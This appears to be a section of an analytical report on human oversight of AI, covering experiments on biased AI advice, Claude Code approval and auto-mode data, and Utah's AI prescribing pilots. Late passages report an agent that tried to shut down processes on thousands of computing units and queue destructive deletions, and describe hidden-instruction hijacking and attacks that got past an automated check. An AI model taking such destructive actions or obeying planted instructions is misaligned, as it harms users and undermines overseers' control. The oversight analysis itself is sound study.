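A later experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals filter out discriminatory advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to be fair, and others from one that discriminated. In a conference summary, they report that participants followed the advice in 55%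 of cases, whether or not it was biased. The fair system reduced gender bias in participants' decisions but not nationality bias.

These participants were not simply rubber-stamping the advice, since they went against it almost half the time, but they did not do so more often when it was discriminatory. One reason may be that discrimination is a pattern across many decisions. A recruiter who sees an AI system recommend one man over one equally qualified woman cannot tell whether it always does that. An auditor can easily check this with a thousand recommendations, so case-by-case review may be the wrong protection against this kind of error.

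HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a similar experiment at the University of Washington. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview, first without advice and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased suggestions. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, and details such as names signalled their race. Participants' choices shifted with the bias of the suggestions. Both experiments used hypothetical decisions, so they can't show how recruiters choose when they will have to work with the person they hire.

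### How people supervise AI agents

Newer evidence comes from AI agents, which use tools to take actions such as running code or sending messages. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, long asked users by default to approve each action. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. That figure alone is as uninformative as a low override rate in a public agency, because most commands are harmless.

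Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous command. A research firm had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. An automated check, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. The published figures imply this overlap:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
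|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Using both the testers and the automated check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed. The commands it missed seem to have been hard for people to catch too, which makes a human a poor backup for this particular check.

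Anthropic sells the product, and the comparison leaves out how often people and the automated check would each have blocked harmless commands. The testers may also have been less careful than developers are with their own work, since they had nothing of their own to lose in a test environment. But they caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Low stakes alone would not explain that decline, but fatigue or habit would.

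Many users had already stopped reviewing individual commands. About 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default on several of its plans.

Users were far more willing to push back on plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code proposed before starting work. Some of these rejections must reflect a change of mind rather than an error by the agent, so the figure doesn't measure accuracy. Still, a plan is short and describes what the agent is trying to do, which the user knows a lot about, while a single command may be hard to judge without its context.

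Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. New users let every action run without approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% to about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent). Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. The Decoder, a technology news site, stresses that experienced users did not intervene much more often.

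Users appear to correct the agent infrequently. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users have the same mix of reasons, they correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns. That may be enough if the agent rarely goes wrong, but the study did not check which uninterrupted turns contained mistakes.

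### Utah's shrinking physician review

Utah is trying a form of oversight that starts strict and loosens if the system does well. In October 2026 it began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health can prescribe acne creams and gels to adults without an office visit. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. In the first, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second, which covers 500 patients, the system prescribes on its own and a physician reviews its decisions afterwards each day. In the third, a physician checks a weekly sample.

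The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a different account. Two independent physicians must approve each prescription at first. A company can apply to advance only after physicians have agreed with the AI at least 95% of the time and the AI has never missed a "hard stop", such as a patient who is pregnant. Later reviews are weekly, and then monthly on at least 10% of cases. The office requires the record for advancing to cover "hundreds of cases", which does not fit a first stage of 100 patients. The office may be describing a general model that individual pilots adapt.

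Nolla puts agreement in earlier cases at more than 96%, so the 95% threshold looks achievable. But a physician who sees the AI's recommendation before deciding may agree out of habit, as the coding testers seem to have done. Planting a few unsuitable prescriptions in the first stage would help show whether physicians are checking. The samples are also too small to rule out rare harm. If nobody found a dangerous prescription among the first 100, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and if nobody found one among 500, it could still be as high as 0.6%.

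In Utah's earlier pilot with the company Doctronic, an AI renews existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. When a physician questioned one, a second physician reviewed it, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two approved. Because only questioned renewals got a second review, a wrong renewal that the first physician approved would have counted as a success. The state has since started an independent review.

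The State of Utah says clinicians agree with Doctronic's AI about as often as they agree with each other. If so, requiring almost complete agreement may in effect require reviewers to defer to the AI. In another Utah pilot, Legion Health must reach more than 98% agreement on its first 250 renewals and 99% on the next 1,000, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. Legion renews a different set of drugs, and its cases may be easier. But if careful physicians would normally differ on one case in ten, the state should treat a 99% rate as a possible sign that reviewers are deferring to the AI, as well as a sign that the AI is performing well.

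From the second stage on, Nolla's patients can start treatment before a physician reviews the decision, much as heart patients receive higher priority before a board reviews their cases. Reviewing afterward is easier to defend for acne, because a patient can stop using a cream. The state also forbids the system to prescribe pills, and the system goes back to full physician review after a serious adverse event.

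Oversight also depends on who reviews the system's decisions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company, Nolla, fully responsible for monitoring the system, and Nolla's chief medical adviser is one of the overseeing physicians. Reviewers affiliated with the company have an incentive to agree with the system, since every disagreement could delay the company's expansion. Audits by the state and outside firms should reduce this problem if they include prescriptions that the company's reviewers approved.

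### What carries over from public algorithms

The role of incentives carries over most clearly to AI oversight. A developer who stops to read every command gets less done, as did a Polish clerk who changed a profile. Anthropic reports that business customers using auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes, though productive developers may also be more likely to choose it. An employer that measures output will therefore tend to discourage careful review, even if its policy requires it.

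The effect of workload probably carries over to more capable AI as well. Spanish police officers raised fewer risk levels when they felt overworked, and the coding testers caught fewer dangerous commands as requests piled up. So adding approval requests can make oversight worse, because reviewers have less attention left for the few important ones.

Defaults are likely to matter at least as much for AI agents, because an agent takes far more actions than anyone can consider separately. When a user clicks "don't ask again", that one click can approve thousands of later actions. An auditor can then see from the records that a person authorised a command, but not whether anyone read it. The same difficulty arises with an altered match run or a Polish interview answer chosen to produce a profile.

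### Where more capable AI differs

Public officials were most useful when they knew something the algorithm did not, such as what a caller had just said about a child. A more capable system can also read the caller's account, and may interpret it better than the official. The overseer's advantage is then limited to information the system cannot get. Some of that advantage, particularly knowing what the person or agency wants, may last longer than any advantage in reasoning. This would help explain why users reject plans much more often than commands.

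An agent may also take hundreds of steps that each look harmless, whereas a bail judge reviews one recommendation about one person. If a task has 100 steps and each carries an independent 0.5% chance of a serious error, the chance of at least one such error is 39%. A reviewer who caught 13.6% of the errors, as the coding testers did, would reduce the chance of an uncaught error to 35%, and a check that caught 89% would reduce it to 5%.

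People seem to supervise hard tasks less than easy ones. In Anthropic's study of agents built by its customers, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come from experienced users who prefer to supervise less closely. This means people are less likely to be involved in the tasks where mistakes are probably hardest to spot.

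Speed makes it harder to rely on review after the event. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent tried to shut down processes on roughly two thousand computing units and queued deletions that would have destroyed work in progress on hundreds of processors. An automated check blocked the operation before it ran. A person watching the session might have interrupted in time, but a weekly review would have been too late to prevent the loss. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of its customers' agent actions are irreversible, so advance approval could focus on that small minority, provided the system can recognise them.

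A neglect score of 13 comes without reasons, but a capable AI system can give arguments for its recommendation. Those arguments could help an overseer who can check them against documents or a second opinion, but otherwise they may only make the overseer more confident in a wrong answer. People in the Parliament Magazine experiment kept following poor recommendations after an explanation, even though the explanation was not meant to persuade them.

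Outsiders can also turn an agent against its user by hiding instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. The software developer Simon Willison worries more about this than about accidents. A points formula for allocating kidneys has no comparable weakness, although people can manipulate the data it uses.

### Fewer errors and machine help with checking

The opposing argument is that better AI needs less correction and can do much of the checking itself. Some evidence from Anthropic's own staff supports this. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Staff may also have intervened less because they trusted the tool more, but the higher success rate suggests that they were not simply letting failures through.

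A human reviewer can become less useful as an AI system makes fewer errors, even if the reviewer's accuracy stays the same. Suppose a system takes 1,000 actions, 100 of them harmful, and a reviewer stops 40% of the harmful actions and 4% of the harmless ones. The reviewer prevents 40 harms and blocks 36 harmless actions. If a better system takes only 20 harmful actions, the same reviewer prevents 8 harms and blocks about 39 harmless actions. Uncaught harms fall from 60 to 12, so the better system is safer, but the reviewer now blocks far more harmless actions than harmful ones. Review would still be worthwhile if one harm were nine times as bad as one needless block, because preventing 8 harms would then outweigh 39 needless blocks.

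Automated checking weakens the claim that nothing else will catch what the supervisor misses. The automated check did much better than the human testers and did not tire. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, supplied attacks that had got past the check. Anthropic then strengthened it, and its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In a separate evaluation by the firm Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack Anthropic's newer models with hidden instructions succeeded while auto mode was on.

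As Willison points out, though, the check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the comparison with human testers. Checks built on similar AI may share the blind spots of the system they supervise, so adding more of them might help less than their separate catch rates suggest. Someone also has to decide what counts as dangerous. Anthropic's customers can list actions that the check must never approve. The check can enforce that list more consistently than a tired person can, but it can't identify what they forgot to include.

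Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Its testers' results are a poor guide to how well such reviews would work, because examining one important change with time to think differs from answering a prompt after dozens of others that day. An organisation could test these reviews by planting errors in them too.
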